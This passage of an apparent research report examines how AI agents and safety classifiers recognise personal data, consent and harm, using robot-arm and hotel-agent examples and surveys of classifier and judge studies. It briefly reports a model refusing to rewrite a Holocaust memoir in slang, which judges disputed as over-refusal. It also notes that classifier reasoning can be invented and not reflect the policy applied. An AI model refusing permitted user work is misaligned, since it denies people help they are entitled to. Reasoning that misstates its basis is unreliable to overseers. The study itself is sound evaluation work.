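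For the agent that ignored the law, the log contains 203 such duties, of which 58 were false. The law-abiding agent had a similar number of false duties, but the lawless agent was really in the centre far more often, so 71% of its duties were genuine, compared with 47% for the law-abiding one. The same thing could happen at the hotel. If its agent leaks less data but its nightly audit misreads forms as often as before, a growing share of the apologies it sends to guests will be for leaks that never occurred.

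The duty to leave is still useful. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule in the middle of each run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell, and switched off any green light. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment, usually with permission that had just lapsed. In 114 of those 152, it was back in a legal cell by the next step.

### A margin of four centimetres

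The agent can comply more often without seeing better. Waldner and colleagues had the planner treat the cube as larger than it was, so the planner counted a push as illegal if it brought the cube too near the forbidden cell. With a margin of four centimetres, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, recovering 24 of the 28.3 percentage points lost to bad marks.

The more cautious agent also reached its goal more often, because breaking the law turns the sign red and stops the arm. This gain depends on the design of the task. A violation would not stop a hotel agent, but withholding every doubtful message will leave some guests without an answer.

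The researchers tried several margins, including four centimetres, and leave choosing the best one to future work. No practical margin would cover the rare errors of 19 centimetres. For those, they suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting margins with a chosen error rate.

### When is the cube in the cell?

The rule "Keep the cube out of the centre cell" can be read in four ways. The cube could count as in the cell when any part of it crosses the line or only when its midpoint does, and passing through could count as a violation or only coming to rest there. The researchers rescored the same runs under all four readings. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule, including runs by a third agent that could break it for a penalty of half a cell's worth of progress per violation.

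| What counts as entering | Ignores the law | Pays a price | Discards illegal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the cube, anywhere on its path | 11.3 | 44.8 | 65.5 |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0 | 49.7 | 83.3 |
| The cube's midpoint, anywhere on its path | 13.8 | 55.7 | 94.8 |
| The cube's midpoint, at rest | 35.2 | 68.0 | 97.8 |

The choice of reading changes the law-abiding agent's score by 32.3 points, more than the 28.3 points lost to bad marks. The robot's behaviour is the same in every row.

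The reading also affects how large the grounding gap appears. The researchers did not rescore the oracle runs, but if only the midpoint counts, the agent already obeys this rule in 94.8% of runs, so perfect perception could add at most 5.2 points. This is probably because the planner was trying to keep the whole cube out, so under the looser reading, half the cube's width (4.5 centimetres) became an unplanned safety margin.

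So even a condition about position needs an operational definition, which states what to measure and when. Jackson's designations serve the same purpose for software. According to Waldner and colleagues, they saw how many readings were possible only when they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule, which a legislator drafting it would never do. They propose that each rule come with the definition its drafters had in mind.

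Rules about data have the same problem. Suppose the hotel's agent puts a guest list in a folder it shares with a marketing firm, then removes it a minute later. An auditor who inspects the folder at midnight will find no disclosure, but one who reads the access log may find one. The rule "The agent must not send *d* to *r*" does not settle which auditor is right.

### Yes-or-no questions about a kitchen

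In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested a setup closer to the hotel's, where a model answers questions, than to the robot arm's, where a probe reads coordinates. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers questions about a scene, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A symbolic planner uses the answers to find a sequence of actions. The model then checks the conditions of each action before the agent carries it out, and the effects afterwards.

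With five open models, this hybrid solved 46% of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, while the same models solved 9% when they chose the actions themselves. On simulated household tasks, such as sorting books or packing food, the hybrid solved 5%, while the models choosing their own actions solved 34%. The researchers had checked that a symbolic planner could solve each household task when given the simulator's true state.

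Accuracy was much lower in the household scenes. The stronger models were almost always right about whether one block was on another, but even the best were right less than 90% of the time about whether an object was open, within reach or next to another object. Merler and colleagues note that "next to" and "reachable" can require some interpretation. An episode can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. On the hardest block puzzles, GPT-5.2 answered 98% of the questions correctly but solved 36% of the tasks. On the hardest household tasks, it answered 82% correctly and solved none.

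The direct method's lead in the household tasks is not evidence of better perception. When one model received a blank image instead of the scene, its success rate with the direct method stayed at 24%. The text described the goal and any hidden objects, and the model could apparently guess the rest from what people usually do with books and drawers. The hybrid's success rate fell to zero without the image.

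Later systems do much better. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and Feng, 2026) reports success above 90% in two other household simulators. It uses open models that first explore the scene to collect the facts a symbolic planner needs. Most of the remaining failures came from collecting those facts, not from planning.

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, reused the *ViPlan* household tasks and made them harder by withholding information about hidden objects. They kept the model's probabilities instead of forcing each answer to yes or no, and looked for plans that would work in all the most likely situations. For example, if a bowl might be in a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first. Success rose from 40% to 87% on the simple tasks and from 0% to 67% on the hard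 ones, although the hard set seems to have had only nine trials.

Asking the model only to report what is in each image can also help. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photographs of block stacks taken from the front and the side, with some blocks hiding others. When a model had to combine both views into one symbolic description, Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions led to a correct plan in 71% of problems, and those from two open models never did. When each model instead reported only the stacks it detected in each view, and a constraint solver reconciled the reports, all three models reached at least 95%.

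With 100 blocks, the two open models failed again, this time by leaving things out. Gemma 4's reports were 92% correct but covered only about a tenth of the scene, and the system treated every unmentioned block as absent. Gemini reported almost everything and reached 84%. A hotel that measured only how often its model's marks were right could overlook the same fault if the model skipped most of a long guest file.

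The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a household agent using GPT-5.2 completed 74% of its tasks when given an accurate list of the objects in view, 64% when the researchers randomly deleted 40% of the objects, and 62% when a vision-language model produced the list. The researchers attribute the last result to systematic mistakes. An object deleted at random may reappear in the list for the next image, but a model that fails to recognize a kettle will probably fail again.

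### From positions to consent

The oracle comparison works for text too. A hotel could take 500 old messages, have a lawyer mark the three conditions in each, and run its engine once on the lawyer's marks and once on the model's. If the lawyer sees only what the model sees, the difference between the two runs measures classification errors. It also reflects missing facts if the lawyer can read the paper notes at the front desk. The hotel can compare the results with and without the notes to learn whether it needs a better model or better records.

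The 28-point loss does not apply directly to other agents. It was measured with one visual model, one size of cube and one grid, and part of it came from predicting the effects of a push. An email agent already has the text it is about to send, so it has less to predict when the condition is "personal data". "Harm" requires more prediction, because whether a message harms someone depends on what people do after reading it.

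A safety margin is also harder to set for text. Four centimetres is the same distance everywhere on the grid, but there is no obvious way to measure how far agreement to "partners who help us improve your stay" falls short of agreement to a travel insurer.

The largest difference is in what the oracle can supply. Once someone has defined "in the cell", the simulator can determine whether the cube is in it. For "harm", or for Anna's agreement to unnamed partners, there may be no true value to substitute for the model's judgment. The hotel would have to use a lawyer's judgment instead, and if two lawyers marked the same 500 messages differently, it would have two measurements of the grounding gap.

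## How well can models recognize personal data, consent and harm?

The hotel's rule depends on two terms from data protection law, personal data and consent. Many norms for AI agents also forbid harm. Models have trouble recognizing all three, though for different reasons. Researchers have published far more test scores for harm than for consent, mainly because online platforms need content filters.

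### The same record in two offices

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone can be identifiable indirectly, for example through a customer number, a location or a combination of physical and social features. The regulation's preamble adds that a person counts as identifiable only if somebody is reasonably likely to use the means of identifying them, given the cost, time and available technology.

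Suppose the hotel's agent is about to send the line "Guest 4471 stayed two nights and had a massage for back pain". The line contains no name, but the hotel can look up guest 4471 in seconds. Whether the marketing firm can identify the guest depends on what other information it has.

The EU's highest court ruled on a similar situation in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It invited them to comment on its preliminary decision, then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning nobody could link a comment to its author without extra information kept elsewhere. Several people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor,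 who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them, and the Board went to court.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the pseudonyms effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, even though the sender can still look up the names. Chiara's case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025), describes this in its title.

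This did not excuse the Board from telling people about Deloitte. The Board owed that duty to the people whose data it collected, so the Court assessed identifiability at the time of collection and from the Board's point of view. Whether Deloitte could later identify those people was irrelevant. The Court also held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so the Supervisor did not have to examine the content, purpose or effects of the comments to conclude that they related to their authors.

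The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes as very closely modelled on the GDPR. If the same reasoning applies to the hotel, its predicate PersonalData(*d*, *p*) is missing an argument. It needs a holder, *h*:

PersonalData(*d*, *p*, *h*) ≈ *d* relates to *p*, and *h* has means reasonably likely to be used to identify *p*

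Whoever writes the norm base must now decide whether the rule against sharing covers data that is personal for the hotel or data that is personal for the recipient. The first condition is easy to ground, because almost everything in a guest file is personal data for the hotel. To ground the second, the agent needs to know what the recipient could find out. A firm that runs the hotel's loyalty scheme may have a list of guest numbers, while a firm that prints brochures probably doesn't.

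However well a model interprets a record, it cannot determine from the record alone whether the recipient can identify the guest. Suppose each pair of cases in a test sends the same record to two firms, only one of which can identify the guest. A classifier that receives only the record must give the same answer for both, so it scores exactly 50%. Adding the recipient's name to the input would help only if the model had information about what was in that company's databases.

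### A definition under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would have changed the legal definition of personal data. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the draft would have added three sentences to Article 4(1). Data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

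The member states rejected the new definition. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft that kept the general definition but said that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual. The member states' October negotiating position also keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the new wording would also clarify when someone is identifiable. As of late October 2026, the European Parliament had not settled its position, so negotiations between the institutions could not begin.

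The current definition therefore still applies, but the outcome could change which records count as personal for which recipients, even if the text of Article 4(1) stays the same. The hotel could update its formal rule in an afternoon, but a detector trained on labelled examples would keep applying the old boundary until someone relabelled the affected examples and retrained it.

### What a detector of names measures

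Software for finding personal data commonly looks for names, telephone numbers, addresses and identity numbers. These are good clues, but they don't match the legal concept. "The woman in room 12 who complained about the vegan breakfast" contains none of them, yet it identifies a guest to anyone with the room list. Conversely, a detector may flag a brewery's switchboard number or the name of a dead composer in a concert programme. Neither is personal data under the GDPR, which covers living people and not companies.

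Developers of safety classifiers often measure whether a text discloses information in a harmful way. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small NVIDIA model that checks text and images. One of its categories is "PII/Privacy", where PII stands for personally identifiable information. In tests on three collections of harmless documents, charts and diagrams, the model wrongly flagged 3% on average. Most of the mistakes involved documents such as forms and scanned pages, which can resemble privacy-sensitive content.

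Those are false alarms for a content filter, but a filled-in form with a customer's name on it contains personal data under the GDPR, however harmless the form is. If the hotel used such a filter to ground its first condition, some of the answers counted as mistakes would be correct, and some of the "safe" verdicts would be wrong.

A category name can also obscure what a score measures. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two safety classifiers lists scores of 0.959 and 0.978 for two kinds of "personal-data" content. These scores measure how often the larger model's replies avoided disallowed content when it was tested as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. Another language model judged the replies. The scores don't show how well the model would find personal data in somebody else's email.

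A capable model should find a guest's name and telephone number in an email nearly every time, so classification errors are probably a minor problem for ordinary identifiers. For pseudonymised records and indirect descriptions, missing facts matter more. Some cases remain indeterminate even with all the facts, because lawyers can disagree about how much effort a recipient is "reasonably likely" to make.

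### Consent leaves few traces

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 adds requirements that are easy to overlook. The company must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also deals with other matters, the request must be clearly distinguishable from the rest. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

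A ticked registration form provides only part of the evidence.

| Requirement | What would settle it | Does the form show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free | What would have happened if the guest had refused | Seldom |
| Specific | The purposes and recipients named beside the box | Yes |
| Informed | What the guest could read before answering | Only if the hotel kept that version of its notice |
| Unambiguous | What the guest did, and whether the box was already ticked | Partly |
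| Not withdrawn | Everything the guest has told the hotel since | No |

Suppose a receptionist tells one guest that he must tick "yes" to get the wifi password, and tells the next guest nothing. Both tick the box. The first guest's consent is doubtful because the hotel made wifi conditional on data sharing that wifi does not need. The two forms are identical, so a classifier given only the forms cannot distinguish the two cases.

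Withdrawals of consent are a more routine problem. Suppose 1,000 guests ticked "yes" on a form and 30 of them later withdrew consent by telephone or at the front desk, but nobody updated the file. A model that reads every form perfectly will mark all 1,000 as consenting and be right in 97% of cases. If the agent then sends all 1,000 guests' numbers to a third party, the only violations are the 30 withdrawals, and the system detects none of them, so its recall is zero. A better model would also miss them because the file doesn't record the withdrawals.

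The duty to demonstrate consent is a legal reason for the engine to treat consent as absent by default when the file contains no evidence of it. This default doesn't help when the record of a withdrawal is missing, because the file still contains the form on which the person consented. If a rule treats consent as continuing unless the file contains a withdrawal, the engine will wrongly find consent whenever the note of a withdrawal by telephone has been lost.

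Models are more likely to recognize a defect when it is in the text. The system from Kim and colleagues caught the Korean employer whose consent forms left out required information, but an ordinary reader with a checklist could have done the same. The published scores count violated articles across whole cases, so they don't include a separate error rate for consent.

Some withdrawals of consent are also put in writing, though often in vague terms. A guest who writes "Please take me off all your lists" has plainly withdrawn from the newsletter. Most people would probably say she has also withdrawn permission to share her details with a travel insurer, but the email doesn't mention sharing, and a model could easily treat it as only a request to unsubscribe.

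A test set built from clear examples will miss most of these difficulties. The nearest example in recent work on safety classifiers concerns sexual consent. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier on categories that separate sexual assault from pornography and erotic content. A language model wrote each text to fit its category, and another checked the label and whether the text allowed an answer. The researchers discarded the texts that failed. This filtering is reasonable for a test of reading, but it removes cases where the text leaves consent unclear. The paper also reports only an overall score for this test, so we can't tell how well the classifier judged consent.

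Legislators can reduce the number of cases that depend on consent. The member states' position on the Digital Omnibus lists situations in which websites could place cookies without asking, including when a cookie is necessary to provide a service. A program would then have to decide whether the cookie is necessary rather than whether the visitor consented. This may be easier, since the answer depends on how the service works and is the same for every visitor.

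Missing facts are therefore the largest source of the gap for consent. A company can make its marks more reliable by using a better model, but it will gain more by keeping better consent records.

### From consequences to a written policy

Harm has no definition comparable to those in the GDPR. In its ordinary sense it refers to consequences. Suppose someone emails the hotel to ask whether Anna Berg has checked in, and the agent drafts the reply "Yes, she is here until Friday". The reply is helpful if the person asking is a colleague bringing her a laptop charger, but it could put her in danger if the person is a violent former partner. To tell the difference, the agent would need to know who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

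Developers usually replace the question of whether a message harms someone with a written policy about content. A hotel's policy might forbid its agent to confirm to an outsider that a named person is staying there. A classifier can often tell from the text whether a message breaks such a policy. Scores for "harm" usually measure agreement with labels made under a policy of this kind, not whether anyone was hurt.

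OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes two ways of building such a classifier. In the traditional method, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. It is not given the policy, so it has to infer the boundary from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier. A policy-reading classifier receives both the policy and the content as text, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a label, so its operator can change the definition of harm by editing the policy text.

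OpenAI released two classifiers of this second kind in October 2025, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are attractive for a norm base because the text that defines a condition can be kept beside the rule that uses it, much like Jackson's recognition rules, but it has not yet been shown that the classifier follows the text.

### What 46.3% means

In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool, scored 52.2%.

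The test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under every one of them. OpenAI does not report how many policies there were. If there were five, and errors under different policies were independent, an overall score of 46.3% would mean about 85.7% accuracy under each policy, because:

0.857⁵ ≈ 0.463

With ten policies, the small model's average accuracy per policy would be about 92.6%. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's would be about 84.5% with five policies or 91.9% with ten, so the small model's lead shrinks to roughly one percentage point per policy. If the errors were not independent, the small model's average accuracy with five policies could be anywhere from 46.3%, if its mistakes always fell on the same texts, to 89.3%, if they never did.

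A symbolic engine often needs something similar to the requirement that every label be right. If a conclusion depends on five marks, getting four of them right may not be enough. The combined score therefore matters to an operator who plans to check several conditions in one call. OpenAI did not report how the models would have done with one policy per call.

The same model did much better on two older public test sets, each scored under a single set of instructions. Its F1 was 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot. GPT-5 scored 79.8% and 81.0%. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better on all of these tests.

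OpenAI lists two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and reading a policy for every item takes time and computing power. OpenAI deals with the second problem in its own products partly by using small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reviews. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent product launches. A hotel with a stable definition and plenty of labelled emails might do better with a trained classifier. If it expects to revise the definition every few months, it may prefer gpt-oss-safeguard despite some loss of accuracy.

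The written reasoning that comes with each label is useful to an auditor, but it isn't a reliable record of how the policy led to the label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

### The same model at 43.6% and 94.1%

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which had scored 43.6% in OpenAI's internal test, reached an F1 of 94.1% when Calvi and colleagues tested it. Their own classifier, Shieldstral, scored 91.3% with about a seventh as many parameters.

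The difference is mainly in the tests. Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" The model assigns a number to each answer, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and the program converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

The test has 90 yes-or-no questions, covering 52 narrow categories and the broader groups above them. A score above 0.5 counts as "yes". For each question, a language model wrote some texts that fit the category and others that fit a neighbouring one. A text about a kidnapping, for example, should get a "no" to the question about physical harm. This is stricter than asking whether a text is unsafe in general, because a model that answers "yes" for any unpleasant content will fail.

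The test is easy in other respects. The researchers designed the narrow categories so that each text belongs to exactly one, and they preferred concrete definitions to abstract legal terms. They also removed texts on which a second language model disagreed with the label. Real emails can fit several categories or be hard to label, and "harm" in a norm base may well be an abstract legal term. So the 94.1% result is best read as evidence that current classifiers can apply a clear, unfamiliar definition to a clear example.

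### When the new rule contradicts the old one

A new definition seems to be much harder for a classifier to follow when it permits what most policies forbid than when it divides familiar harms in a new way.

*SingGuard* (2026), a text and image classifier from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes with a test of whether models can apply newly written rules. The test has 2,000 examples that pair content with such rules. Some of the rules change the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse, while others are distractions that leave it unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B, without further training, was right 64.7% of the time, and SingGuard was right 74.2% of the time when it checked the rules one by one before answering.

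That is a clear improvement, but the baseline for this test is high. If the four kinds of case were equally common, a model that knew the usual verdict and ignored every new rule would score 50%. On that assumption, SingGuard scored about halfway between this baseline and a perfect score. Language models also wrote the rules and cross-checked the labels, so the answer key partly reflects model judgment.

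SingGuard's developers describe a plausible cause of the remaining errors. Their model gives a quick verdict before reasoning through the rules. After ordinary training, it tended to stick with that verdict, and its reasoning could become a justification for it. In a later training stage, the developers stopped rewarding or penalizing the quick verdict and rewarded only the final answer, to give the model more room to correct itself.

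Written reasoning does not reliably help models apply a policy. Singh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's classifier with and without it, under custom policies for nine domains or roles. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game developer's policy and from 0.86 to 0.89 for a tax policy. It lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film company's policy and from 0.91 to 0.86 for a general safety policy. Average F1 was 0.85 with and without reasoning. The training data included policies from finance and several other fields, so not all of these domains were new to the model.

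### Training on one policy

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier trained on one policy applies another. They took images that broke a safety policy and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 of these pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows everything in the test, while the strictest forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

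The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on labels from one policy and tested it on all five. The table shows its accuracy under policy 1, where no image is unsafe, and its F1 under the others.

| Training | Policy 1 (permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
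| On policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The dramatic result in the second row is unsurprising because every training label under policy 1 was "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" whatever the image or the policy. The last row is more informative. Training on the strictest policy improved the score under that policy by 14 points and changed the others by between −7 and +4, so the model learned little that transferred. Piao and colleagues describe severe drops under the two most permissive policies, but the model was already bad at those before training.

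The scores are hard to compare across columns because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. Under policy 5, 59% of images are unsafe, so a program that called every image unsafe would get an F1 of about 74%, higher than the untrained model's 70.3%. Unsafe images are rarer under the more permissive policies, and this alone tends to lower F1.

An existing image classifier, QwenGuard-7B, shows the effect more directly. It scored 84.6 on its developers' own test set but 32.8 overall on the five-policy test, where the general model without safety training scored 48.7. (The separate scores in the paper average 36.1 and 49.3, so the order is the same.) In one example, the policy explicitly permitted photographs of guns in museums, but QwenGuard flagged a historical revolver in a museum-like display on the ground that firearms violate the policy.

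Piao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts under a supplied policy. This did much less damage to the model's general abilities, but on the five-policy test their best version scored 49.4, less than a point above the general model. The models and the image set were small, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model would read an email policy. The QwenGuard result is still a good reason to be suspicious of a score from a single test set.

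### Why one good score is not enough

A classifier can get a high score under a new definition without using it. Suppose the hotel changes its definition of harm to include confirming that a guest is staying there. Of 1,000 test messages, 960 get the same label under both definitions. A classifier that still applies the old definition perfectly will score 96% but get all 40 affected messages wrong. If the test set contains no affected messages, it will score 100%.

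A fixed taxonomy is a set of categories that stays the same in training and testing. A model's score on one also can't show whether the model applies the written definition or has learned which texts people usually label as harmful, because models of these two kinds behave differently only when the definition changes.

In the Shieldstral experiments, a model trained only on public safety data had an F1 of 88.5% on an established safety dataset but 61.1% on the paper's new categories. Its precision on the new categories was 90.8% and its recall was 46.0%, so what it flagged was usually right, but it missed more than half of the violations. Adding 4.4 million synthetic examples that contrast neighbouring categories raised F1 on the new categories to 84.4%, while F1 on the established dataset fell slightly, to 87.1%. Anyone who looked only at the established dataset would have concluded that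 the extra training made the model worse.

The 84.4% may be somewhat inflated, because the same language models wrote both the synthetic training examples and this validation set. Different models wrote the texts for the final test, where Shieldstral scored 91.3%.

For a more useful small-scale test, the hotel could take 50 messages whose correct label depends on a particular sentence in its policy and run each one twice, once under the current policy and once with that sentence changed. If the classifier gives the same answer both times, it probably isn't using that sentence. The hotel should also include messages whose correct label the change does not affect, since a classifier might react to any edit.

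When the policy is clear and the message is complete, classification error is the largest source of the gap in these tests, and better models should reduce it. When "harm" keeps its ordinary meaning, missing facts again contribute to the gap, because the agent still doesn't know who is asking about Anna. The scores probably understate indeterminacy, since several research teams removed examples on which their judges disagreed.

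## What if reasonable classifiers disagree?

Research teams drop disputed examples because accuracy requires an answer key, so it is undefined when a condition has no correct answer in a given case. Suppose the hotel tests its model on 100 messages. The right mark for consent is clear in 80 of them, and competent lawyers could reasonably differ on the other 20. The model gets 76 of the 80 right, or 95%. To report one figure for all 100, the hotel has to choose an answer for each of the 20. Depending on its choices, the same model scores anywhere from 76% to 96%.

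### What a majority label leaves out

The usual way to settle a disagreement is to ask several people and treat the majority's answer as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show what this loses. Most tests use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one option. A response set instead lets the rater pick every option that seems reasonable.

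Suppose 100 privacy lawyers have to say whether Anna's agreement to sharing with unnamed "partners" covers the travel insurer. Twenty think "yes" is the only reasonable answer, twenty think "no" is, and sixty think either is reasonable. If the sixty all pick "no" out of caution, 80% of the answers are "no". The answer key is then "no", and a model's "yes" counts as a mistake, although 80 of the 100 lawyers consider it reasonable. If the sixty had picked "yes" instead, the key would be "yes", even though no lawyer had changed their mind about which answers are reasonable.

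Guerdan and colleagues write this as:

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would give on careful reflection, *E* is the effect of lapses in attention, *F* describes how people pick one option when they accept several, and *O* is the distribution of answers the researcher sees. In Anna's case nobody lapses, and *F* alone turns an even split into a large majority. The effect matters in practice. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language, the standard method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, finds that studies of code also tend to merge legitimate differences into one label.

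Response sets make the scoring fairer, but they don't determine what the agent should do. Either mark passes for Anna's form, but the agent still has to send her number or hold it back.

### What agreement statistics measure

Without an answer key, researchers often report how far the judges agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

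*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of the hotel's messages. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If each approved only half the messages, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from studies with different mixes of cases are therefore hard to compare.

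A very low kappa can come from such a mix. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, using other models as judges. To check the judges, they paid three people to mark 60 responses as complying or not with statements in OpenAI's specification. The kappas between pairs of people were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the high share of compliant responses.

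They also report that the model judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other two people did. Average agreement with the first person was 0.25 for the models and 0.10 for the other two people. For the second person, the averages were 0.17 and 0.12, and for the third, both were roughly zero. This is weak evidence that models can replace human raters, because the sample is small and the people agreed with each other so little that their level of agreement is easy to match.

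Agreement also doesn't show that the shared answer is right. In one *SpecEval* case, a user's friend is unconscious beside a pool, an ambulance is on its way, and the user asks how to perform CPR. Three models gave instructions, and every judge marked all three responses as violations. The specification told models to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the narrow wording against its purpose.

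### Three judges, one specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) reports a larger comparison using the same OpenAI document. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full specification, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response, then judged the response "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Across 5,000 responses, Claude judged 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

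Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.42. This follows from the published rates. The average pair of judges agreed on 72.25% of responses, and the average flag rate was 40%, so chance agreement was about 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52 and kappa was (0.7225 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42. These figures also imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 58% of the responses and split two to one on the other 42%.

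Claude had a higher flag rate, but greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement, as the last two columns of this table (calculated from the published rates) show.

| Pair | Agree | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

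OpenAI's o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of responses but disagreed on nearly a quarter of them. A hotel choosing between them by flag rate alone would miss this disagreement.

Some disagreements are about how to apply a term. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response gave an outline that omitted both. OpenAI's o3 found no false statement in it, but Claude considered the omission itself a failure of factual accuracy. On another request, for a bank's loan-assessment method, o3 flagged a made-up teaching example for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted the example as educational.

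A third disagreement is about which principle takes priority. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini defended the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, while Claude held that users may have their own material transformed. Ranking the two principles in the norm base could settle this disagreement, but it would not settle whether an incomplete curriculum is "factual".

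These rates probably overstate disagreement in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force a choice between two values. The judges are also more than a year old, and newer models should make fewer reading mistakes. But the researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations, which better reading won't necessarily reconcile.

### People disagree about harm in patterned ways

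Human judges are the natural baseline. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who rated the harmfulness of 225 prompts, with their four-point scale reduced to two points. The researchers had deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong. Replacing the original labels with the combined human ratings still raised a classifier's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

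In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact.

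The case therefore affects the rating much more than the person judging it does, but the differences between people are systematic. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. If a company recruits its reviewers from a single group, they will agree more but have a narrower idea of harm.

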